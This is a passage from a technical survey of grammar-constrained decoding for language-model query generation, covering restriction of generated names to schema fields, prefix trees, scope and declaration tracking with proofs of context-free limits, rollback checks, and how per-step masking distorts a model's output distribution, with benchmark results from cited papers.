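Enforcing the template helped the smallest model a lot and slightly hurt the strongest. A strong model can ignore a wrongly chosen template that appears only in its prompt, but a mask forces the model to follow it. The artificial past versions also make the gains look large. On 73 BIRD questions with a real match among the other questions, enforcement raised Llama's accuracy to 89.0%, compared with 83.6% using similar past queries.

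In the main test, the system found the right template for 92% of the questions that had one and rejected all templates for 89% of those that had none. The remaining mistakes lowered accuracy on questions without a template by 3 to 7%.

TeCoD also shows that a grammar can be too strict about spacing. Jivani and colleagues put two to five spaces at random between the words of their templates, which doesn't change what the SQL means, and enforced the exact text. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 32.1% for CodeS-1B and from 92.1% to 57.5% for Llama, while a 2-billion-parameter Granite model lost less than 2 points. Enforcing an unfamiliar layout apparently made it harder for some models to fill in the right values. TeCoD's own grammar therefore accepts any amount of space and several ways of capitalising keywords, so each model can write in its usual style.

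One of its remaining errors comes from a rule that is too permissive. In SQL, two single quotation marks in a row inside a string stand for one literal quotation mark, so the grammar allows the pair anywhere in a string. In one query, the model ended the text `'Huitième édition'` with two marks instead of one. The grammar treated the pair as part of a string that was still open, where any character could follow, so the model wrote the rest of its query inside the string. Forbidding the pair would prevent this but also block names such as O'Brien.

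## Restricting names to those in the schema

Even a grammar that matches its dialect exactly accepts the invented field `status`. To block it, a developer has to replace the grammar's open identifier with a closed list of the table's real field names.

### From an open identifier to a closed list

Four steps produce the list:

1. A program reads the schema from the database. For the toy language, it finds the table `logins` and the fields `user`, `ip`, `time` and `result`.
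2. It writes these names into the grammar as alternatives.
3. It escapes any characters that have a special meaning in the grammar notation, so that the engine reads every name as literal text.
4. The masking engine compiles the new grammar like any other.

The toy grammar then looks like this (the rule for `compare` stays the same):

```
query     ::= "logins" stage*
stage     ::= "|" "where" value compare value
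            | "|" "extend" NAME "=" value
            | "|" "summarize" aggregate "by" field
aggregate ::= "count" "(" ")" | "dcount" "(" field ")"
value     ::= field | STRING | NUMBER | "hourofday" "(" value ")"
field     ::= "user" | "ip" | "time" | "result"
```

`NAME` remains only after `extend`, where the query makes up a name for a computed field. (Using that name later in the query is a separate problem.)

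Suppose the query so far is `logins | where ` and the model assigns the highest probability to the invented field. The table shows the probability of each next token without a mask, with the old grammar, and with the new one.

| Next token | No mask | Open identifier | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `status` | 0.55 | 0.647 | 0 |
| `result` | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.833 |
| `user` | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.167 |
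| Tokens that both grammars forbid | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding writes `status` with the open identifier and `result` with the closed list. Sampling from the closed list would still pick `user`, a real field but the wrong one, about one time in six.

Inserting the names takes some care. In most grammar notations, the bar between alternatives separates everything on its left from everything on its right. A program that pastes two field names straight into the rule for `dcount` therefore produces a faulty rule:

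```
aggregate ::= "dcount" "(" "user" | "ip" ")"       -> accepts dcount(user and ip)
aggregate ::= "dcount" "(" ("user" | "ip") ")"     -> accepts dcount(user) and dcount(ip)
```

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with parentheses and escaping, the position accepts exactly the listed names. They also test their program with lists of 300 names and with names designed to break out of the grammar.

The guarantee against invented names has three main conditions: every position that refers to a name must use a list of allowed names, no list may be empty, and the lists must contain only names that exist. If a developer lists the fields allowed after `where` but forgets those allowed after `by`, the model can still invent a field after `by`. If a list is empty, Zhang and colleagues' system can fall back to an open identifier, which lets the model continue but removes the guarantee at that position.

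Editing a grammar by hand for every database would be tedious. *Schema-Constrained Grammar-Guided Generation of GQL Queries from Natural Language* (Melo and Pan, 2025) describes how to automate this for GQL, the ISO standard language for querying graph databases. A developer edits the grammar once to add placeholders for node types, relations and properties, and a program fills them in from each schema. In the paper's example, a sports database has a relation `PLAYS_FOR` with a text property, `position`, and a whole-number property, `points_scored`. The expanded grammar accepts only these two properties in a `PLAYS_FOR` pattern and checks the type of each value.

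Melo and Pan target personal assistants that run on a user's own device, where the model must be small and each user's data may have a different schema. They expect the grammar to reduce or remove the need to describe the schema in the prompt, which would save computing time. They don't test this, and leaving out the schema is risky because the mask blocks invalid names without showing the model the full list of valid ones. The model would have to choose the first token of a name without knowing which names begin with it.

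### Prefix trees

Each field in the toy example was a single token, but real names often take several. A prefix tree stores names token by token and merges shared beginnings. Here is the tree for a table with the fields `source`, `source_ip`, `source_port` and `status`:

```
start
├── source          (complete name)
│   ├── _ip         (complete name)
│   └── _port       (complete name)
└── status          (complete name)
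```

At the start of a name, the mask allows `source` and `status`. After `source`, it allows `_ip` and `_port`. It also allows whatever may follow a finished name, such as `==`, because `source` is itself a field. After `_ip`, the name has to end, so the model can't write `source_ip_address`.

With a prefix tree, the mask needs only the branches directly below the current position, so the decoder doesn't have to search the whole list of names at every step. This makes prefix trees practical for very large sets of names. However, a tree that stores only one way of splitting each name into tokens blocks other valid splits. If it stores a different split of `source`, for example, it blocks `so` followed by `urce`, although the resulting text would be the same.

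A tree also contains no information about the rest of the query, so another program, either a parser or a simpler state tracker, has to recognise when the model has reached a point where a name belongs and which tree applies there.

### Narrowing the list by context

A model restricted to a list of every column in the database can still select `c_name`, a customer column, from the table `LINEITEM`. To prevent this, the list has to depend on what the query already contains.

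Restricting field names to those in the schema is easy in languages like KQL, where the table comes first. By the time the model reaches `where`, the checker can determine which fields to allow. In SQL, the columns come first, after `SELECT`, and the table comes later, after `FROM`. The checker can limit the columns to those in the right table only if an earlier step has chosen the table. Otherwise it has to allow every column in the database at first, and could then restrict `FROM` to tables that contain the columns the model chose.

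Variables cause a similar problem in graph queries. In Melo and Pan's example, a query defines `v2` as a team and later uses `v2.birthplace`, but only players have a birthplace. Their grammar accepts this because it doesn't record what `v2` stands for. They propose to catch such errors by analysing the finished query.

A decoder that keeps track of variables can prevent the error instead. *Shoonya* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) describes one for graph databases. After a variable and a dot, it allows only properties that belong to that variable's type, and between nodes it allows only relations that can connect them. It can also track a Cypher query inside a JSON string, where the query appears when a model calls a tool. Adding this ability let 33.3% of a 350-million-parameter model's tool plans run, up from 0%, with no further training.

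The list of allowed names can also depend on the clause. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a mask for databases with sensitive columns, where a policy may permit a column in one clause and forbid it in another. In its example, the mask for a `WHERE` condition removes `users.email` and `orders.amount` but leaves `users.area` and `orders.status`. All four columns exist, so the mask enforces permissions as well as blocking invented names.

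### A controlled test on SQL columns

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B three times on each of 30 Spider tasks, using a SQL grammar that let any identifier fill the column position. All 90 queries named a missing column. The researchers then changed only that position, restricting it to a list of the selected table's columns. No query named a missing column, and all 90 returned the right result.

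This contrast exaggerates the benefit, because the open-identifier grammar forced the model to fill a gap in a query whose other parts were largely fixed. When the same model wrote its queries without any mask, 87% ran and 76% returned the right result, so the list raised the share of correct results by 24 percentage points.

The queries were also simple, although Zhang and colleagues call the 30 tasks hard. The grammar fragment they show as an example fixes `SELECT` and `FROM singer` and leaves only a single column for the model to fill in. In a related test with 60 queries, the model generated an average of 6.6 tokens per query with the list and 22.9 without a mask. A perfect score on such short gaps is weak evidence of how well the method handles queries with several joins and subqueries.

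Another set of simple queries shows how much of the gain comes from narrowing the list to one table. The last column measures the model's remaining freedom by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens the mask allowed at each step.

| What the column position accepts | Right result | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|
| Any identifier | 0% | 249.8 bits |
| Any column in the database | 85% | 17.9 bits |
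| Any column of the selected table | 100% | 13.8 bits |

Restricting names to columns that exist anywhere in the database removed most of the model's freedom and most of the errors. Excluding the columns of other tables accounted for the last 15 percentage points.

Using a larger model didn't solve this problem. When the grammar allowed any identifier as a column name, none of the queries from the models with 20 and 27 billion parameters ran.

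Closed lists are especially useful in languages that don't report a missing name. In jq, which extracts data from JSON, a query for a field that doesn't exist returns `null` without an error. Zhang and colleagues found that a grammar allowing any identifier led to these nulls, while one that listed the real fields gave the right answer in all seven test cases.

### Lists of entities and relations

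A query on a knowledge graph has to name individual entities, such as people and films, as well as relations. A film's identifier is part of the data rather than the schema, but the model can invent it in the same way.

Lee and Shin (2024), in *SPARKLE*, trained BART, an older language model, to write SPARQL, after replacing opaque identifiers with readable ones. For example, `m.0693l` became "[quentin tarantino (film director)]". During decoding, one prefix tree restricts entity names and another restricts relation names. A mask also blocks names that don't fit the links in the graph. In the paper's example, the director Michael Bay has no `write` relation, so the mask blocks `write` after his name. After a relation, the mask allows only entities that occur with it.

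The table shows F1 scores for the answers that the queries return.

| Constraint | SimpleQuestions-Wiki | LC-QuAD 1.0 | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 57.3 | 63.9 |
| Only real entities and relations | 78.7 | 64.9 | 70.1 |
| Also only combinations found in the graph | 79.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |

Constraints reduced the share of queries that couldn't run from 27.9%, 12.4% and 17.5% on the three datasets to close to zero. Most of the improvement came from the lists, except on LC-QuAD, where the check on combinations contributed about half.

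Narrowing by context can also make an early mistake worse. If the model picks the wrong one of two people with similar names, the mask then allows only that person's relations. Lee and Shin observed this problem with greedy decoding. On LC-QuAD and WebQSP, widening the beam helped up to a width of about 7.

Using the data as a constraint can also block correct queries that return no results. If someone asks which films Michael Bay wrote, the correct answer from the example graph is an empty list. The mask blocks the query that would return it, so the model has to generate a query about something else.

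The model in *Ontology-Guided, Hybrid Prompt Learning for Generalization in Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) first writes a SPARQL skeleton under a grammar mask, with placeholders for entities, relations and variables. It then fills in the names, and a second constraint makes each one match the type of its placeholder. The decoder also favours relations found near the entity in the graph. For the question "Who plays Ray Barone?", about a television character, this steers the model towards the relation for television actors rather than one for film actors.

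With all constraints on, the share of WebQSP questions with a correct top answer rose from 65.5% to 73.8%, and the F1 score on LC-QuAD rose from 70.2 to 79.1. These gains also reflect the grammar and the skeleton, so they don't isolate the effect of restricting names.

### Listing whole queries

*GraphRAFT* (Clemedtson and Shi, 2025) goes further by listing every query the model may write. Both authors work for Neo4j, the company that created Cypher. The system first finds the entities in the question and matches them to nodes in the database. A program then uses the schema to list all Cypher queries that follow short paths around or between these nodes. At each generation step, the mask allows only tokens that continue at least one of the listed queries.

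One question in the paper asks for a gene linked to both a metabolic pathway and the disease X-linked ichthyosis. The program lists 33 possible queries. The model would have closed the quotation marks after "ichthyosis", but the node is called "X-linked ichthyosis syndrome", so the mask blocked the quotation mark and the model had to complete the name.

Clemedtson and Shi tested a 9-billion-parameter model on questions about a biomedical graph with 129,000 nodes, using versions trained on all, a tenth or none of the training data. The table shows the share of questions where the first answer was right, and the average share of a question's right answers that appeared among the first 20.

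| Training data | First answer right, no mask | First answer right, mask | Found in first 20, no mask | Found in first 20, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.8% | 44.2% | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| 10% | 35.7% | 41.1% | 60.5% | 76.1% |
| None | 0% | 14.7% | 0% | 27.5% |

The zero in the last row is unsurprising because the prompt didn't contain the schema, so the model had no source for this database's node and relation names. With full training, it had apparently learned most of the names, and the mask hardly changed the first answer. The mask helped most when training data was scarce.

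Listing whole queries gives low coverage because the model can only choose among those the program generated. It can't add a count or a date condition that the templates lack.

### A constrained system for ISO graph queries

In *Natural-Language-to-GPML*, a follow-up to *Shoonya*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) extend their decoder to the path patterns of the new ISO standard. These patterns let a query specify, for example, whether a path may visit the same node twice. Their company develops the graph database used in the tests.

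The decoder runs inside the database and reads node types, relations and properties directly from it. It also enforces some rules of query structure, and a verifier runs candidate queries before the system accepts one. With this setup, a 350-million-parameter model solved all 36 questions in one test. Its first greedy answers solved only 18, so half of the score depended on the later steps. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru added two of the verifier's rules after finding faults on these same 36 questions, so the perfect score is less impressive.

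Most of their results without constraints come from other questions, so comparing those with 36 out of 36 would be misleading. A fairer comparison uses 160 questions about business and scientific data, which they ran both without a mask and through a separate server that applies one:

| Model | No mask | No mask, best of four candidates | Masked server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 25.6% | 25.6% | 33.1% |
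| 1.3 billion parameters | 33.8% | 36.9% | 35.6% |

The mask clearly helped the smaller model. The larger one did about as well without it, and even with the mask it got almost two thirds of the questions wrong.

The server also limits values to a closed list. Inside quotation marks, it allows only text that occurs in the user's question. This stops the model from inserting values from its training data, such as the code `MAR-71`, which an earlier version had written into unrelated queries. But it requires users to know how values are spelled in the database. In the toy language, a request for "unsuccessful logins" doesn't contain the text `fail`, so the model couldn't write the correct condition.

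### Stale schemas

A list of fields goes out of date just as a list of functions does. If a company adds a field `country` to `logins` but doesn't update the list, the model has to use another field, and the query may run and return the wrong result.

Reading the schema again for every query avoids this problem, provided it is fast enough. Engines that need minutes to prepare a grammar are too slow, but prefix trees are much quicker to build. *Shoonya* reads the live schema and builds its trees in 30 to 38 microseconds, or 56 if it also indexes the stored values. It is this fast partly because it runs in the same process as the database, so a service that fetches the schema over a network would take longer.

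The model also has to handle names that were not in its training data. Lee and Shin trained SPARKLE with the April 2016 version of DBpedia, then switched to the October version. Without retraining, it wrote correct queries about the Go match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which was new in the database, and about Bob Dylan's awards, a relation added after his Nobel Prize. These were only two handpicked questions. Across their three datasets, the F1 score was 83.5 when every name in the query had occurred in training and 74.4 when at least one had not.

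### Names that need quotation marks

Some names need quotation marks in the query, such as BIRD's table `order` or any column with a space in its name. The program that builds the list then has to convert the name twice, once for the query language and once for the grammar:

```
name in the schema:     failure reason
text in the SQL query:  "failure reason"
text in the grammar:    "\"failure reason\""
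```

Zhang and colleagues' proof covers only the conversion into the grammar. If the program doesn't also convert a column name into SQL, the mask allows the name only without the quotation marks it needs, and every query that uses the column fails. Without the mask, the model might have added the marks correctly and failed only occasionally.

### Very large catalogues

SPARKLE keeps the links between entities and relations in memory, and Lee and Shin report that memory use grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Looking up the links also takes time. On WebQSP, the constraints raised the average time per question from 0.45 to 0.94 seconds.

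Kantz and colleagues instead build a short list for each question about DBpedia by searching for real names similar to the model's first guess. They could have put every class and link type into the first grammar, but it could not have enforced which links may connect which classes, so they expected more invalid graphs. If the search misses the right link type, the short list excludes it, as any grammar that is too narrow would.

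## Names that the query itself defines

A list of the table's real fields is correct only at the start of a query, because later stages can add fields and remove them. This query counts the different addresses seen in each hour of the day:

```
logins | extend hour = hourofday(time) | summarize dcount(ip) by hour
```

The schema doesn't contain `hour` because the query creates it, so a mask that lists only the four real fields blocks `hour` after `by`. The model then has to pick something else. If it picks `time`, the query runs but counts addresses per exact moment instead of per hour.

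The `summarize` stage causes the opposite problem. Its output has one row per hour and only two fields, the hour and the computed number. KQL names such a number after the function and the field, here `dcount_ip`, and the toy language can do the same. The right list therefore changes twice within one short query:

| Query so far | Fields that exist |
|---|---|
| `logins` | `user`, `ip`, `time`, `result` |
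| `... \| extend hour = hourofday(time)` | `user`, `ip`, `time`, `result`, `hour` |
| `... \| summarize dcount(ip) by hour` | `hour`, `dcount_ip` |

An analyst who wants only the busy hours could add `| where dcount_ip > 100`. The fixed list blocks this condition but allows `| where user == "ann"`, although `user` no longer exists at that point. Replacing the list with an open identifier would allow `hour` and `dcount_ip`, but it would also allow `status` again.

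### The same problem in SQL and Cypher

SQL queries define several kinds of names. This one finds addresses with more than ten login attempts:

```
WITH busy AS (SELECT ip, COUNT(*) AS n FROM logins GROUP BY ip)
SELECT b.ip FROM busy AS b WHERE b.n > 10
```

Here `busy` is a common table expression, a temporary table that exists only within the query. The column `n` is computed, and `b` is an alias, a short name for a table. None of the three is in the schema. The second line uses `b` before `FROM` defines it, so a mask that required every name to be defined earlier would block legal SQL.

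In Cypher, `WITH` passes selected variables to the next part of the query and drops the rest:

```
MATCH (p:Player)-[:PLAYS_FOR]->(t:Team)
WITH t, count(p) AS size
WHERE size > 20
RETURN t.name, size
```

After `WITH`, the query can use `t` and `size` but no longer `p`. A name's scope is the part of the query in which the name is valid.

### Why one grammar can't check declarations

No context-free grammar can require every name to have been declared earlier. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an argument in the tradition of Robert Floyd's proof for the programming language ALGOL 60. In the toy language, it concerns queries of the following form, where *v* and *w* stand for any names spelled with only the letters `a` and `b`:

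```
logins | extend v = 1 | summarize count() by w
```

No field of `logins` is spelled that way, so such a query is legal only if *w* is the same name as *v*. The proof then has four steps:

1. Suppose that a context-free grammar generates exactly the legal toy queries.
2. Keep only the queries of the form above. A regular expression can describe this form, and the strings of a context-free language that match a regular expression always form a context-free language too.
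3. Delete everything except the two names and put `#` between them. This step also keeps the language context-free. The result contains strings such as `ab#ab` and `bba#bba`, in which the second half repeats the first.
4. This is the copy language, which a standard theorem shows is not context-free. So the grammar in step 1 can't exist.

The parser's stack gives an intuition for the theorem. A stack returns its items in reverse order, so a parser could store `abb` and check that the next name is `bba`, its mirror image. It can't check that the next name is `abb` again. (The proof needs at least two letters, because with only one the parser could simply count them.)

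### Why switching between prepared grammars isn't enough

If a query can declare only a few possible names, the developer can write a grammar for each combination of them and switch between the grammars as the query grows. For `hour` and `day`, this takes four grammars, covering neither name, `hour` alone, `day` alone, and both. With *n* possible names it takes $2^n$ grammars, which is over a million for 20 names.

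Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite number of grammars is enough when the names are unlimited, if the mask must never allow an undeclared name and never block a name that the query has declared and may use. The proof uses the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole.

Suppose a developer has prepared 100 lists of names. Consider 101 unfinished queries that differ only in the name of the computed field, from `h1` to `h101`. The first is:

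```
logins | extend h1 = hourofday(time) | summarize count() by
```

Each query now needs a list for the position after `by`. Since there are only 100 lists, at least two queries share one, for example the queries that declare `h7` and `h52`. If the shared list contains `h7`, it allows an undeclared name in the `h52` query, and if it doesn't, it blocks a declared name in the `h7` query. Either way the mask breaks one of the requirements, and the same reasoning works for any finite number of lists.

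The result holds for any rule the system uses to choose among its prepared lists. The rule can depend on the whole query so far, and it can even be one that no computer could calculate. Combining the lists doesn't help either, because a finite number of lists has only a finite number of combinations.

The proof assumes that the language lets a query declare a name and use it later, that the number of possible names is unlimited, and that every list is fixed before generation starts. Many real products don't strictly meet the second assumption because they limit the length of a name, but the number of possible names is still far too large to prepare a grammar for every combination.

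If a developer only requires that undeclared names are blocked, some queries can get stuck. When the only legal names are those the query has declared, two queries with no declared names in common may share the same list of allowed names. Any name on that list would be undeclared in at least one of the queries, so the list must be empty and the model has no token to write.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a mask meets both requirements exactly when its list, at every point, equals the set of names declared so far. The result is not very surprising, but it shows that a program has to work out the list from the query while the model is writing it. The theorem applies equally to any way of doing this, and *Synchromesh* already did it in 2022.

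### Asking what may follow

Poesia and colleagues built the completion engine in *Synchromesh*, which tells the decoder what may come next, in two layers. The first comes automatically from an ANTLR grammar and determines which kinds of terminals may follow. The second, which somebody has to write for each language, supplies the actual names. For SQL, it does the following:

1. When the query gives a table an alias, the engine records the pair in a symbol table. From then on, the query must refer to that table by its alias.
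2. After an alias and a dot, the engine looks up the table and allows only its columns.
3. If `SELECT` uses an alias that doesn't exist yet, the engine makes a note of it and requires the query to assign it a table later.
4. A subquery gets its own layer of the symbol table, so it can define new aliases or reuse old ones without affecting the outer query.

In the paper's example, a user asks which city has the most departing flights. GPT-3 joined the tables for flights and airports but swapped their columns, treating `AirportCode` as a column of the flights table and `SourceAirport` as a column of the airports table. Both columns exist, so a single list of the database's column names would have allowed the mistake. The completion engine resolved `T1` to `Flights` and offered only that table's columns after `T1.`.

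The engine works with whole terminals, so for each candidate token, the decoder splits the resulting text into terminals and checks each one with the engine in turn. If the text ends partway through a terminal, the decoder checks whether that terminal can still be completed. In the toy query, `by ho` is acceptable because `ho` can still become `hour`.

The results on Spider are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from GPT-3 and Codex. For the smaller, 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, the engine raised the share of executable queries from 43% to 66% and execution accuracy from 16% to 20%. Poesia and colleagues switched all the SQL rules on or off together, so these figures don't show how much tracking aliases contributed.

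### Generating, checking and rolling back

Another approach is to let the model finish a name, then check the name and delete it if it is wrong. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for writing such checks. The tool adds three operations to SynCode's grammar mask. `forward` generates text until a chosen grammar symbol, such as a column name, is complete. `view` returns the symbol's text, and `backward` deletes it and returns the model to its earlier state.

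The *IterGen* SQL program stops after every table or column name and looks it up in the schema. If the name doesn't exist, the program deletes it and the model generates again. Under greedy decoding the model would write the same name each time, so *IterGen* multiplies the probability of tokens it has already deleted by $(1-\gamma)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of deletions and $\gamma$ is a setting, 0.7 in the SQL tests.

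If the model gives `status` a probability of 0.55 and `result` 0.25, it writes `status`, and the check fails. The penalty reduces the probability of `status` to 0.165, so the model writes `result` on the second attempt. The method can also penalise a correct name that begins with the same token as the wrong one. If the model had written `source_address` for a table with the field `source_ip`, the penalty on `source` would make `source_ip` less likely too.

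Ugare and colleagues tested nine models on the 1,034 Spider questions, with greedy decoding and the schema in the prompt. The table compares SynCode's mask with and without the name check for six of these models.

| Model | Runs, mask only | Runs, with check | Right result, mask only | Right result, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 28.3% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 60.7% | 80.0% | 32.7% | 50.7% |
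| Llama-2-7B-chat | 40.8% | 64.5% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.8% | 81.4% | 34.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.6% | 89.5% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 85.6% | 88.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |

The check helped most where many queries still failed to run with the mask alone. In one case, a model with only the mask wrote `FROM cre_Doc_Template_Mgt`, which is the name of the whole database. With the check, it used the right table, `templates`. For the better models, the gain was about one percentage point. These models are old, and none has more than 8 billion parameters.

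Many queries still failed to run, for at least two reasons. First, the program stops after 20 calls to `forward`, counting correct names as well as wrong ones, and returns what it has generated so far. Between 1% and 11% of questions reached this limit, depending on the model. Second, the check receives only the name and the schema, so it can't determine whether a real column belongs to the tables in the query.

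The SQL program, as printed, doesn't handle names that the query itself defines. Its grammar lets the model choose any alias, but the check looks for names only in the schema. If a query computes `COUNT(*) AS n` and then sorts by `n`, the check would apparently reject `n`. A developer could fix this by using `view` to collect the aliases and accepting those too. Rollback has an advantage when SQL uses an alias before defining it, because the program can postpone the check until `FROM` is complete.

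Chen and colleagues object that `view` returns plain text, so the developer has to write code to parse a name like `b.n` and find out what `b` refers to. Their metamodel method also rolls back, but it records each finished element as an object linked to others, so it can check a reference directly, whatever notation the language uses.

### Rebuilding the grammar after each declaration

Zhang and colleagues keep the ordinary grammar mask but replace the grammar as the query grows, a method they call decode-time grammars. A model first writes a sketch of the program with gaps, each marked with the kind of thing that belongs there. A second pass then fills in the gaps one at a time. In the toy language, this would work as follows:

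1. After `logins`, the program loads the table's four fields into its list of available names.
2. The model fills the `extend` gap with `hour = hourofday(time)`. The program extracts `hour` and adds it to the list.
3. When generation reaches the gap after `by`, the program writes a new piece of grammar from the current list:

```
field ::= "user" | "ip" | "time" | "result" | "hour"
```

4. The masking engine compiles this piece, and the model chooses one of the five names.

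To handle scope, the program keeps names in a stack of frames. Each new block of code opens a frame, and names declared in the block disappear when it ends. If an inner and an outer frame contain the same name, the program uses the inner one. An open frame can gain names but not lose them, so a stage like `summarize` would have to close the frame with the old fields and open another with `hour` and `dcount_ip`.

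The list changes only between gaps. If one gap covered both the `extend` and `summarize` stages, `hour` would not yet be on the list when the model had to use it. Whoever prepares the grammar therefore has to end each gap right after a declaration.

When a list is empty, the fallback to an open identifier lasts only until the program declares something. An empty list can also be a useful warning, before the model has written any of the name, that the sketch probably lacks a declaration.

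The tests that involve newly declared names come from programming languages. When the grammar allowed only declared names, 9 of 12 TileLang programs by Qwen3-0.6B compiled, as did 10 of 12 by a 20-billion-parameter model and 8 of 12 by a 27-billion-parameter model. When it allowed any identifier in the same positions, none of the 36 programs compiled, and every failure involved an undeclared name. In P4, a language for network equipment, all 8 programs compiled with the restriction and none did without it.

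DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large model that kept writing `T.Buffer` when unconstrained, also produced 20 TileLang programs under such grammars. None contained an undeclared name, and 19 gave correct numerical results.

These results show that the method works for names the model has just declared, but not how well it works for SQL aliases or computed columns, because the tests on Spider columns used a list that was complete before generation started. SQL would also be harder because the method relies on declarations coming first. An alias used in `SELECT` would not be on the list yet, and the method has no equivalent of *Synchromesh*'s note to define it later.

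### Tracking types as well as names

A decoder that knows what each name stands for can also block real names of the wrong type, such as `user` in `hourofday(user)`.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for a large part of TypeScript. The method records the type of every declared variable and searches for ways to turn an unfinished expression into the type its position requires. It more than halved compilation errors when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, whereas a perfect syntax mask could have removed only about 6% of those errors.

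In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let developers write their own rules as functions that remove forbidden programs from the set of programs the text could still become. The decoder blocks any token that would leave this set empty. They tested the tool on enforcing TypeScript's types and on generating a program equivalent to a given one, but not on query languages.

### What has to be trusted

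Zhang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the program that maintains the list. They assume that every name on the list matches a declaration visible at that point in the text, but don't prove this for any particular language. The mask blocks a legal name if the program fails to extract `hour`, and allows an illegal one if the program doesn't remove `user` after `summarize`.

A program cannot always extract declarations from the query text alone. The database generates some names itself, such as `dcount_ip`, so the program has to know how the database names its results. A common table expression that begins with `SELECT *` defines columns without listing them, so the program has to look them up in the underlying table.

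Scope rules also vary between dialects. For example, SQLite lets a `WHERE` condition use a computed column's alias from the `SELECT` list, but PostgreSQL rejects it. A scope tracker written for one dialect is therefore wrong for the other, just as a list of functions would be.

The masking engine must also interpret each new piece of grammar as intended. Zhang and colleagues tested this in XGrammar with 24 kinds of lists, some with names containing quotation marks, line breaks and other special characters. The engine accepted all 90 valid names and rejected all 772 invalid strings. These results are good evidence for simple lists of names, but they don't prove that the engine is correct, and the theorem still assumes that it is.

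## How masking changes what the model chooses

Even when the grammar and the lists of names are correct, a mask can lead the model to generate a legal query that would have been unlikely without the mask. This happens because the mask removes illegal tokens one step at a time, without accounting for how likely the model is to generate an illegal token later.

### A legal query that answers another question

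Suppose the analyst again wants the number of distinct IP addresses per user, and the query so far ends in `summarize `. The model gives `count` a probability of 0.7 and `dcount` 0.2, with the other 0.1 on illegal tokens. After `count`, it gives `_distinct` 0.9 and an opening parenthesis 0.1. After `dcount`, it gives the parenthesis 1. The table shows the product of these probabilities along each path.

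| Continuation | No mask | Legal continuations only | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count_distinct` | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Other illegal text | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| `dcount(` | 0.20 | 0.741 | 0.222 |
| `count(` | 0.07 | 0.259 | 0.778 |

Most of the probability of `count` came from the invented function `count_distinct`. Of the two legal continuations, `dcount(` is almost three times as likely as `count(` under the model (0.20 against 0.07). But the mask allows `count`, since `count(` is legal, and rescales its probability to 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.778. At the next step it blocks `_distinct`, leaving only the parenthesis. Greedy decoding therefore always writes `count(`, and sampling does so almost four times in five. The query runs but returns the number of login attempts instead of the number of addresses.

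### The two distributions

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the complete query $y$ without a mask. Its own distribution over the legal queries is

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y' \in L(G)} P(y')} \quad \text{for } y \in L(G)$$

This divides the probability of every legal query by the same number, so their proportions stay the same. Masked decoding rescales at every step instead. If $Z(x)$ is the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows after the text $x$, a legal query comes out with probability

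$$M(y) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z(y_{<t})} = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z(y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Now the divisor depends on the path. It is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for `dcount(` but 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for `count(`, which therefore gets a boost ten times as large. In general, masking favours paths on which the model was likely to write something illegal.

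In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show this effect with a grammar that accepts `00000` and all five-digit binary strings that start with 1. When they asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time without a mask and 30% of the time with one. The model started with 0 in about half of cases, and the mask then left `00000` as the only possible string.

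They also give the exact correction for each step. Let $c(x)$ be the probability that the model, continuing from $x$ without a mask, ends up with a legal query. Sampling from $Q$ means choosing token $v$ with probability

$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)\, c(xv)}{\sum_{v'} p(v' \mid x)\, c(xv')}$$

In the example, $c$ is 0.1 after `count` and 1 after `dcount`, which gives the correct ratio of 0.07 to 0.20. An ordinary mask in effect sets $c = 1$ for every token it allows. Because $c$ depends on all possible continuations, calculating it exactly is impractical, so the remedies below estimate it or work around it.

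They can only restore the model's own probabilities. If the model had given `count(` the higher probability from the start, sampling from $Q$ would still usually give the wrong query.

### Why greedy decoding leaves legal queries alone

Rescaling the allowed tokens' probabilities keeps them in the same order, so under greedy decoding a mask cannot change a query that was already legal. Chermsirivatana and MacCormick use this argument to rule out distortion as the reason their 3B and 7B models lost accuracy.

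So under greedy decoding, a fall in accuracy suggests that the checker is blocking legal text. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report such a fall with a mask that enforces TypeScript's types. StarCoder2 7B solved 56.7% of one set of programming problems without the mask and 52.1% with it, and they attribute the drop to limitations of the checker.

The argument doesn't apply to the toy query, because unmasked greedy decoding would have written `count_distinct`, which is illegal. It also doesn't apply to sampling, where a mask can change the relative chances of two legal queries. With greedy decoding, distortion affects only queries that would otherwise have failed, so it should matter most for small models and unfamiliar dialects.

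### Discarding illegal queries and learning from them

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes as drawing outputs without a mask and discarding those that break the constraint. In the example, 27% of attempts are legal, so getting a legal query takes 3.7 attempts on average. If only one query in a thousand were legal, it would take an average of a thousand attempts.

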